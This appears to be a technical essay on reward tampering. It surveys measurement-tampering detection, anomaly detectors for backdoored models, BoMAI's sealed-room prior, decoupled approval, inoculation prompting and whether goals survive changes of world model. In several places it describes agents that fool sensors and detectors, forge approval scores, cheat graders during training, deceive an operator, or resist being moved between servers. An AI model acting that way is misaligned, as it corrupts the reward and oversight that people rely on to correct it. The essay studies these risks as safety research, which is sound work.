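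One dataset consists of short Python programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a list. The measurements check the greatest shine and greatest hardness of any item in the list, and whether the list's printed description contains the word "Diamond". A program can pass all three checks without the diamond by leaving an equally hard rock in the list and rewriting the code that reports shine and prints the description.

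The most successful methods used the models' internal activity, and one of them relied on failed tampering. If two measurements report a diamond and the third doesn't, something has probably interfered with them. The team trained a simple classifier to recognize the internal activity that goes with such disagreements, then used it to look for similar activity in cases where all the measurements agreed.

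| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The method based on disagreement did best but was far from perfect, and the baselines failed |
| Text with artificial editing rules | The method based on disagreement clearly beat the baselines |
| Whether a program is correct, given its test results | The baselines did better than the more elaborate methods |

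*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a summary posted online, reports that no method came close to a model trained on the true answers. The new methods did worst on the program-correctness dataset, which is the closest to what developers face now. The team created the mismatches itself, so none of the datasets contains tampering by an AI that was trying to raise its reward.

Another approach is to flag unusual internal activity without deciding in advance what tampering looks like. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed this for the diamond vault. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models that answer correctly for some named characters and use a faulty rule for others. They measured how often each detector rated a random faulty case as more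 anomalous than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral 7B but 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

Some of the detectors' earlier success may have come from the names in the data. In the original data, "Alice" always marked the correct answers and "Bob" the faulty ones, so a detector could do well by checking for "Alice". When Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each role, detection became harder on most tasks. Because the name and the faulty reasoning had always occurred together, the detectors had a version of the problem they were meant to solve.

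*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that measures how far a model's behavior on a new input can be traced to a set of trusted examples. It scored at least 0.98 on language models with *backdoors*, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when it sees a trigger. It worked even when the models had been altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that read internal activity. This is progress, but someone planted those backdoors. An agent that has worked out a new way to fool its sensors may use much the same reasoning as it does for honest work, which could make the deception harder to detect.

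A good detector would let designers withhold reward when an agent tampers, which would remove much of its incentive to do so. But the detector would also become part of the reward channel, so the signal hypothesis would then be "reward comes when the measurements look good and the detector doesn't go off". An agent that held this hypothesis would have a reason to fool the detector too.

### A prior that penalizes memory

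Designers can change an agent's prior without examples of tampering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the agent from the earlier example that shares a sealed room with its operator. BoMAI optimizes only for reward in the current episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so its rewards for that episode are fixed before its actions can affect the outside world.

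But those rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which could be altered later. BoMAI might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually changes the memory cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, BoMAI's experience can't rule out that tampering would raise its reward, so even in a safe room it may still believe that it would.

The prior is meant to settle this. Each of BoMAI's hypotheses is a program that predicts observations and rewards. During an episode the program has only $\ell$ cells of working memory, while between episodes it has as much as it needs. A program that follows events outside the room during the episode has to use some of the limited memory for them. A program that treats the outside world as frozen can leave those calculations until the door opens. In the simplest version, the prior weight of a program $\nu$ is

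$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

so each additional cell multiplies the weight by $\beta$. Suppose that following the outside world takes 60 more cells. If $\beta$ is ½, the prior odds against the program grow by a factor of $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$. If $\beta$ is 1/16, the factor is $2^{240}$.

BoMAI also has less reason to experiment than the agent in Cohen's later argument. It plans using only its most probable hypothesis, so a less probable, unwanted hypothesis doesn't affect its plans. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to hand the episode to a human mentor, who chooses the actions.

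The safety proof depends on Cohen and colleagues' Space Requirements Assumption. A hypothesis is *benign* if, according to it, an episode's rewards don't depend on anything that the episode's actions cause in the outside world. The assumption is that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate one does. If this holds, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign hypotheses approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

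The team examined the assumption using ten simulated tasks from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, a public list of programs for standard reinforcement learning problems. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest layer as a rough measure of memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a measure of the task's size.

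| Task | State variables | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger tasks generally went with wider networks, but the team acknowledges that this is weak support for the assumption. The assumption compares a model of a room with a model of the same room plus the outside world, and the team found no data on environments nested in that way. The widths also depend on which programs people happened to submit, and they differ by a factor of four between two tasks of equal size.

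BoMAI's prior is meant to exclude any hypothesis, whether about the signal or the world, that would give BoMAI a reason to change things outside the room. So even if the assumption holds, the prior isn't meant to favor world-state hypotheses.

| What BoMAI might believe reward depends on | Would the prior work against it? |
|---|---|
| Whether patients outside recover because of its advice | Yes |
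| A stored number that an outside process could change | Yes |
| The number the operator enters | No |
| How convincing the operator finds the answer | No |

The hypothesis about patients is closest to what many designers would want, but the prior disfavors it. BoMAI would do best by giving answers the operator finds convincing, which may still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they consider deception inside the room fixable, unlike an attempt to take over the world.

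The proof also covers only BoMAI's eventual behavior. For the time before that, the team argues informally that BoMAI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. No computer could run BoMAI as defined, and a robot that has to collect cans around a city can't do so from a sealed room.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

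Uesato and colleagues' remedy, decoupled approval, has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy at each step. The agent takes one and asks a supervisor how good the other would be. Training then uses the answer to adjust the probability of the action the agent asked about.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to collect a can, which deserves an approval of 1, or to cover the camera, which deserves 0. Covering the camera also adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor sends. With ordinary feedback, the robot receives 1 for the can and 10 for covering the camera, so it learns to cover the camera. With decoupled feedback, it receives these scores:

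| What the robot does | Score when it asks about the can | Score when it asks about covering the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the can | 1 | 0 |
| Covers the camera | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

The can comes out ahead by 1, exactly as it should. Tampering raises both averages equally, so it doesn't change which action training favors. In general, let $a$ be the action taken, $\tilde a$ the action asked about, $A$ the true approval and $c$ the corruption. The average update to the policy $\pi$ is

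$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A(\tilde a)+c(a))\,\nabla\log\pi(\tilde a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(\tilde a)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tilde a)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c(a)]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(\tilde a)\big]$$

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to one, so the corruption drops out. Uesato and colleagues proved that the method gives the right incentives for a natural class of corruptions, and it worked in complex three-dimensional environments where agents could tamper.

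The corruption cancels out only if it doesn't depend on which action the agent asks about. Suppose covering the camera instead lets the robot send false scores of 10 for covering it and 0 for the can. The averages become 0.5 for the can and 5 for covering the camera, so the robot learns to tamper. An agent that understands its training well enough to forge specific answers can therefore defeat the method. Supervisors also have to judge actions that nobody carried out, which is hard when the plans are complicated.

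Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing tampering, but it doesn't make the agent take its reward to be about cans. An agent that already pursued high scores for some other reason could still plan to forge them.

### Scoring the modelled world

Designers could also avoid making the agent infer its goal from rewards. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 applying an agent's utility function to its learned model of the environment instead of its observations. Everitt and colleagues (2021) include rewards based on such a model among their design principles for removing the incentive to tamper with a reward function's inputs. They treat tampering with the function itself as a separate problem, and an agent has no reason to do it if it judges future plans by its current reward function.

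An agent with the magic box would then calculate the value of a plan from the number its model predicts the box will display. If it imagines covering the lens with a sheet of paper that shows 0.9 while the box displays 0.4, the plan is worth 0.4. The agent gains nothing from the paper, and it has no reason to run Cohen's test because it isn't trying to explain its rewards.

The difficulty is finding the box in the agent's model. If the model learned its own concepts, designers need a translator from those concepts to theirs, and training one on examples again leaves open whether it becomes a direct translator or a human simulator. The model may also not distinguish the box from its picture. If so, covering the lens will seem to the agent to change the display. Even a correct translation may stop working when the agent revises its concepts.

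A goal about the world also creates a learning problem that a goal about the signal doesn't, because the agent may not be able to tell how well it is doing. Suppose one of two levers feeds an animal in a closed room, and nothing the agent can observe reveals which one. If the agent pulls the left lever a fraction $p$ of the time, it succeeds with frequency $p$ if the left lever is correct and $1-p$ if the right one is. In the worse case, it fails at least half the time, however long it practices.

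If the agent can open a hatch and look, which takes ten steps, it loses about ten feedings and then always succeeds. Vanessa Kosoy studied this kind of problem in *Reinforcement Learning With Imperceptible Rewards* (2019). She considers agents that don't perceive their reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by running an experiment, which may lose them some reward. She derives a limit on how much reward they lose while learning.

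The magic box usually meets that condition, since an agent that wants the display to be high can remove the paper and look again. But the agent can't learn by experiment whether the designers meant the reward to be about the display or the camera's picture if every observation would be the same either way. Designers therefore have to build the answer in or give the agent some other evidence of their intentions.

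### Starting a language model in the right place

Cohen's interviewer asked why designers couldn't simply tell an agent to make the world better. Cohen answered that an agent's program receives observations and chooses actions, and that nobody had a convincing way to turn a sentence into a rule for choosing the actions its writer intended. Language models weaken this objection because they respond to instructions and usually interpret them as intended. But developers also train them on rewards, which can reinforce either following an instruction's intended meaning or pleasing the grader.

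Geodesic's toy model shows why it could matter which of these an agent starts with. The agent has a few possible motives, and training strengthens each in proportion to its current probability times its advantage, which is how much more reward it earns than average. Two motives that earn equal reward have equal advantages, so the more probable one gains more from every update.

Suppose a model fails 80% of its tasks at first. It succeeds in 15% of attempts by trying to help the user and in 5% by trying to please the grader. Following the toy model's average update gives these results:

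| Success rate | Helping the user, compared with pleasing the grader |
|---|---|
| 20% | 3 to 1 |
| 90% | 12 to 1 |
| 99% | 39 to 1 |

If the starting shares were reversed, the final ratio would be too. The success rate would rise along the same curve, so developers who watched only the reward couldn't tell the two runs apart.

The benefit of a good start can disappear if cheating earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work solves 80% of tasks and cheating always gets the reward. If 19% of attempts begin as honest work and 1% as cheating, the first update strengthens honest work about 14 times as much as cheating. But once the average reward reaches 0.8, honest work earns no more than average and is no longer strengthened, while cheating still is. With enough further training, cheating replaces honest work.

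Real training also uses random samples of a model's attempts, and an early streak of successful cheating can be enough to push the model toward more cheating. Geodesic found that some runs learned to cheat from starting points that looked safe when it calculated the average update exactly. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced this variation.

These results come from a toy model with a few numbers, not from language models. Geodesic also cites an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of transcripts to give them a chosen blend of behaviors. Reinforcement then produced changes similar to those in the toy model. The blends were artificial, and Geodesic calls for examples that arise more naturally.

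Developers can change the starting point by choosing the text a model learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of writing about AI behavior. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This supports Turner's suspicion that models partly imitate the AIs they read about.

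The misalignment score doesn't measure which reward hypothesis a model favors, though developers could check that with the contrastive fine-tuning used on o3. Even if a model starts out better, the improvement might not last through long reinforcement learning. In the earlier model of varied training, an agent with a very small initial tendency to seek reward could still become reward-seeking if it trained in enough environments.

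### Giving permission to cheat

*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions during training so that the unwanted behavior is what the user asked for. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they told the model during training that it always speaks Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English once they removed that prompt. The prompt already accounted for the Spanish, so there was less pressure in training to change the model's general habits.

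MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the idea to models that were learning to cheat on coding tasks. Adding one line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable cut the resulting misaligned behavior by 75% to 90%, although the models still cheated in more than 99% of cases during training.

Bayes' rule suggests why this could help. One hypothesis is that reward comes from doing what the user wants, and another is that it comes from satisfying the grader. Without the extra line, every reward for cheating is evidence against the first. If the prompt permits cheating, both hypotheses can predict the reward equally well, so their relative odds don't change. Real networks don't literally update this way, but the comparison shows how a prompt could stop a faulty reward from teaching a model to care about the grader.

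Inoculation can therefore protect a tendency to do what users want, but it doesn't create one. Developers have to know roughly what kind of cheating to permit, because exploiting a flaw that the prompt doesn't cover would still train the model to satisfy the grader rather than the user. The model also keeps the cheating skills it practiced, so it may cheat when a later user's instructions resemble the training prompt.

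## Whether a world-directed goal survives a change of world model

An agent that takes its reward to be about the world ties its goal to something in its world model. If it later replaces that model with a better one, the new model may not contain that thing. A model's *ontology* is the set of objects and properties it uses, and an *ontological crisis* happens when a change of ontology leaves an agent's goal without a clear meaning.

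The standard example is an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics. They define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, and the AI's world model treats carbon atoms as basic objects. Then the AI learns that atoms have parts, and that those parts are better described as quantum fields than as little balls. Its new model no longer has carbon atoms as basic objects, so the goal is defined in terms of objects that the model doesn't contain.

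A person would say that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, but the AI's goal doesn't include a rule that identifies carbon atoms this way. Someone also has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12, should count toward the goal.

If the AI can only consider worlds made of basic atoms, it still has to explain the quantum experiments. Its best explanation might be that a huge computer, built from basic atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and would ignore the diamonds in front of it.

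### Translating a goal between two models

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a way to transfer a goal from an old world model to a new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. For every action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has the tables $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new one has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

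The method looks for two maps. The first, $\phi$, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and the second, $\psi$, goes the other way. Good maps let each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent should be able to translate the current state into the old model, take the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc measures the errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two distributions match, and picks the maps that minimize the total:

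$$\sum_x \Big[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U_0(t)$$

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A simple search from random starting points found several maps between the old and new models that no small change would improve. The best of ten runs matched the two ends correctly and divided the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, as most people would want.

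### A case to work by hand

A smaller corridor shows where the ½ comes from. Suppose the old model has two cells, left and right, and the new one adds a middle cell. The agent moves one cell at a time and has no useful sensors. The ends map to the ends, and the middle cell maps to the old right cell with some probability $p$.

The map back, $\psi$, comes from the new model's movements. In the old model, moving left always ends in the left cell. In the new one, moving left ends in the left cell from two of the three cells and in the middle cell from the other. Based only on these predictions, the best match therefore sends "old left" to the new left cell with probability ⅔ and to the middle with probability ⅓. "Old right" maps to the new right cell and the middle with the same probabilities.

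We can now use the new model to predict the old one. An agent that moves right from "old left" should end in "old right". With probability ⅔ it starts in the new left cell and reaches the middle, which counts as right with probability $p$. With probability ⅓ it starts in the middle and reaches the right-hand end. The chance of a correct prediction is therefore $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 p$. For the reverse move it is $1 - \tfrac23 p$. Since the correct outcome is certain in the old model, each divergence is minus the natural logarithm of the corresponding chance.

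| $p$ | Correct when moving right from "old left" | Correct when moving left from "old right" | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅓ | 1 | 1.10 |
| ½ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | ⅓ | 1.10 |

The best value of $p$ is ½. (Choosing $\psi$ and $p$ together changes the ⅔ to about 0.61 but leaves $p$ at ½.) If the agent wanted to be on the right, the three cells now have utilities of 0, ½ and 1.

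The agent still prefers the right-hand end when it can get there. But if it must choose between standing in the middle for certain and a 40% chance of reaching the end, it chooses the middle, because it values the middle at 0.5 and the gamble at 0.4. If its designers cared only about the end, it should have gambled. The 0.5 comes from how the middle cell behaves under movement, not from how much anyone would value standing there.

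Symmetry creates a worse ambiguity. Suppose a diamond is in one of two identical closed boxes, and the agent's only action swaps their contents. The new model also has two states. One map matches each box with itself, and another swaps them. Both have a total divergence of zero, but if the agent wanted the diamond in the first box, the second map makes it want the diamond in the second box. De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the models' structure, not on the states' labels, so the method can't choose between the two maps.

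De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it requires too much computation for large ontologies. But it shows that the translation problem can be stated precisely, and that preserving predictions isn't always enough to preserve a goal.

### Why the signal may have an advantage

A goal about the agent's own inputs avoids this crisis. De Blanc points out that the possible sequences of inputs stay the same when everything else in the model changes, and that AIXI, which maximizes the values in its reward channel, relies on this. A new world model must still predict the next reward, so it will have a link to the reward input, but it may have no part that corresponds to "diamond".

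An agent that infers its goal from rewards has no need to translate that goal when its world model changes, because each of its hypotheses already combines a world model with a pointer. If atomic physics failed, every hypothesis built on it would lose its weight. The remaining hypotheses would be built on the new physics, and the description lengths of their pointers in that model would determine the odds between them.

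In the earlier example, the world-state pointer took 40 bits and the signal pointer 45, which favored the world-state hypothesis by 32 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model can describe the old target only in a roundabout way that takes 60 bits, while the signal pointer still takes 45. The odds are now about 33,000 to 1 in favor of the signal hypothesis. They changed only because the agent learned some physics, not because it tampered with anything or saw a misleading reward.

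Past rewards help the world-state hypothesis survive a change of world model, because any pointer into the new model has to fit them. If the agent was rewarded for diamonds and not for glass, a pointer that includes glass doesn't fit. But past rewards don't determine whether the pointer should include cases that never came up, such as diamonds made of carbon-14, and they fit the signal hypothesis equally well.

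The advantage also applies only to a goal about a number among the agent's inputs, not to a goal about the device that delivers that number. The agent's concept of a camera or a memory cell can break down just as its concept of a diamond can. But the agent has to rebuild its bridge rule to predict its inputs, and it can use the rebuilt rule to identify the device again.

De Blanc still finds a goal about inputs unsatisfactory, since the agent may manipulate the signal.

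### What a concept points to

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes a more general form of the difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about trees, cars and other people, but these are *latent variables*, which a mind infers from its raw inputs and doesn't observe directly. People also want the real things, not just their estimates of them. For example, someone can want a missing friend to have lived a happy life even if they will never find out whether the friend did.

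When a goal is about something that exists only in one agent's model of the world, it is hard to say what another agent should do to satisfy it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but a better model of the world contains no ghosts. An AI trying to help will make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but its own model may have no variable for the happiness of ghosts. An agent that replaces its own model with a better one faces the same problem with its earlier goals.

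Wentworth thinks that some concepts do refer to something in the world. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice that examining one tree reveals a lot about other trees. This pattern helps with prediction, so other minds have a reason to find it.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* generalizes this. As *Natural Abstractions* summarizes it, many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. If that is true, a goal about trees or diamonds could survive because each new model would contain roughly the same category, even if in different terms. People wanted diamonds before anyone knew they were carbon, and still do. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis, and the diamond example doesn't settle how widely the hypothesis holds.

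### When a translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept must be available to another. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable has to account for everything that connects $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

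- **Mediation:** given $\Lambda$, the two sets of observations are independent.
- **Redundancy:** either set is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

Their example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the details of one part carry no information about the details of the other.

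If Alice's variable $\Lambda$ meets both conditions, it is a function of whatever variable Bob uses. Bob's variable must account for all information shared by $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $\Lambda$ is shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, and $\Lambda$ would be a function of his variable in both cases only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determined it.

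The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose a stone is equally likely to be diamond or glass, and a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. After one test, an agent still has about 0.47 of its original 1 bit of uncertainty about the stone, so two single tests are far from redundant. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each batches of nine independent tests, the uncertainty after either batch is at most about 0.01 bits. "This stone is diamond" is then close to being a natural latent.

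The theorem about natural latents is the best available reason to think that a goal can survive a change of model, but it applies only if the two models agree about the observations in question. Old and new physics agree about ordinary tests on diamonds, so the theorem can apply there, but they disagree about the experiments that caused the change. Natural latents also don't always exist, and designers may want something that isn't one, such as a good world.

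The theorem also doesn't favor the world over the signal. The memory cell, the log and the weight update can all hold the same number, so it can be read from any of them. If nothing else connects them, that number is a natural latent too. If an agent's world-directed goal survives because it is about a natural latent, a goal about its reward device could survive equally well.

### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

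Huh and colleagues' *platonic representation hypothesis* (2024) holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. If this is true, one network's concepts are probably available in another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers haven't agreed on what the representations converge to.

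Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. The better a materials model was at predicting energies, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. The representations of chemical models that take text strings as input also partly matched those of models that use the positions of atoms. But on structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models had similar representations that contained little information, so that kind of agreement wouldn't help an agent find diamonds in unfamiliar physics.

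World models can converge too. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what would happen in five simulated environments, giving each network a different fixed vision system. Networks with transformer-based vision systems grew more alike over training in most environments. For several pairs, the team could join layers from two networks with a small adapter and still plan successfully. The network with a ResNet, an older type of vision system, stayed different. Poor performance doesn't fully explain this, because the ResNet version succeeded 76% of the time in one maze task, about as often as three of the transformer-based versions.

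Other tests examine exactly what the networks share. A common measure takes an item, such as a captioned photograph, and finds its ten nearest neighbors in each network's representations. If two of the ten neighbors are the same for both networks, the item's score is 0.2.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can look more alike by chance. They corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity remained. By one standard measure of overall similarity, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances.

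In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) replied that some agreement extends beyond neighborhoods. They compared the shortest networks of links that connect all the items and found that these also converge, though exact distances converge much less. But in *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that about 88% of the links two models shared in this test joined an item to its nearest neighbor. They also showed that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, so they consider global convergence an open question.

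The most serious doubt for a goal about diamonds is whether the networks agree in enough detail. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the neighbor score between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the pool of possible neighbors grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. Both models recognize cars, but given a photograph of one, the image model might pick cars in the same pose, while the language model picks captions about the same make.

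Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the measure, since the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. This explanation also implies that the networks agree less about fine distinctions than about broad categories. A goal about diamonds depends on fine distinctions, because an agent that confuses diamonds with good imitations will make whichever is easier to produce.

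An agent that improves its own model may do better than these comparisons suggest, because its old and new models learn from the same senses. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same kind of data stayed stable as they added items. These studies show that a translation may be available, but none tested whether an agent would use it to keep pursuing the same goal after its representations changed.

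### When the signal changes too

The signal's advantage depends on the agent keeping the same inputs. De Blanc assumes it does and leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, note that the traditional framework treats the agent's computation as happening outside its environment. Engineers can unplug a real machine's reward channel, which is impossible in that framework.

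Suppose engineers move the can robot's program from server A to server B and switch off A. Before the move, three signal hypotheses fit every reward: reward is the number in A's memory cell, the number in the cell of whichever machine runs the program, or the number the training algorithm uses. An agent that holds the first expects the move to end its rewards, so it has a reason to resist. An agent that holds the second may not mind. An agent that wants cans in the bin has the same criterion for success after the move as before.

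If an agent is copied and both servers keep running, one copy may receive a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. The original goal doesn't determine whether the agent should care about one copy's reward, the sum or the average. Orseau (2014), in *The Multi-slot Framework*, developed a formal model for multiple AIs that people can copy. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) considers a similar question about a teleporter that takes a body apart and rebuilds it elsewhere from new matter. It calculates a ratio that is near one if the trip is an acceptable way to travel and near zero if it amounts to suicide, and adds that the theory will matter for software agents that move across the internet.

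Developers copy programs and replace hardware far more often than physicists overturn basic theories. An agent trained on many machines would already have evidence against the hypothesis that reward is the value in one machine's memory cell, which leaves broader hypotheses such as "the number the training algorithm uses". But developers often stop training a model once they release it. No algorithm then computes updates from the model's actions, so that number doesn't exist, and an agent that wants it to be high is much like a person who wants ghosts to be happy.
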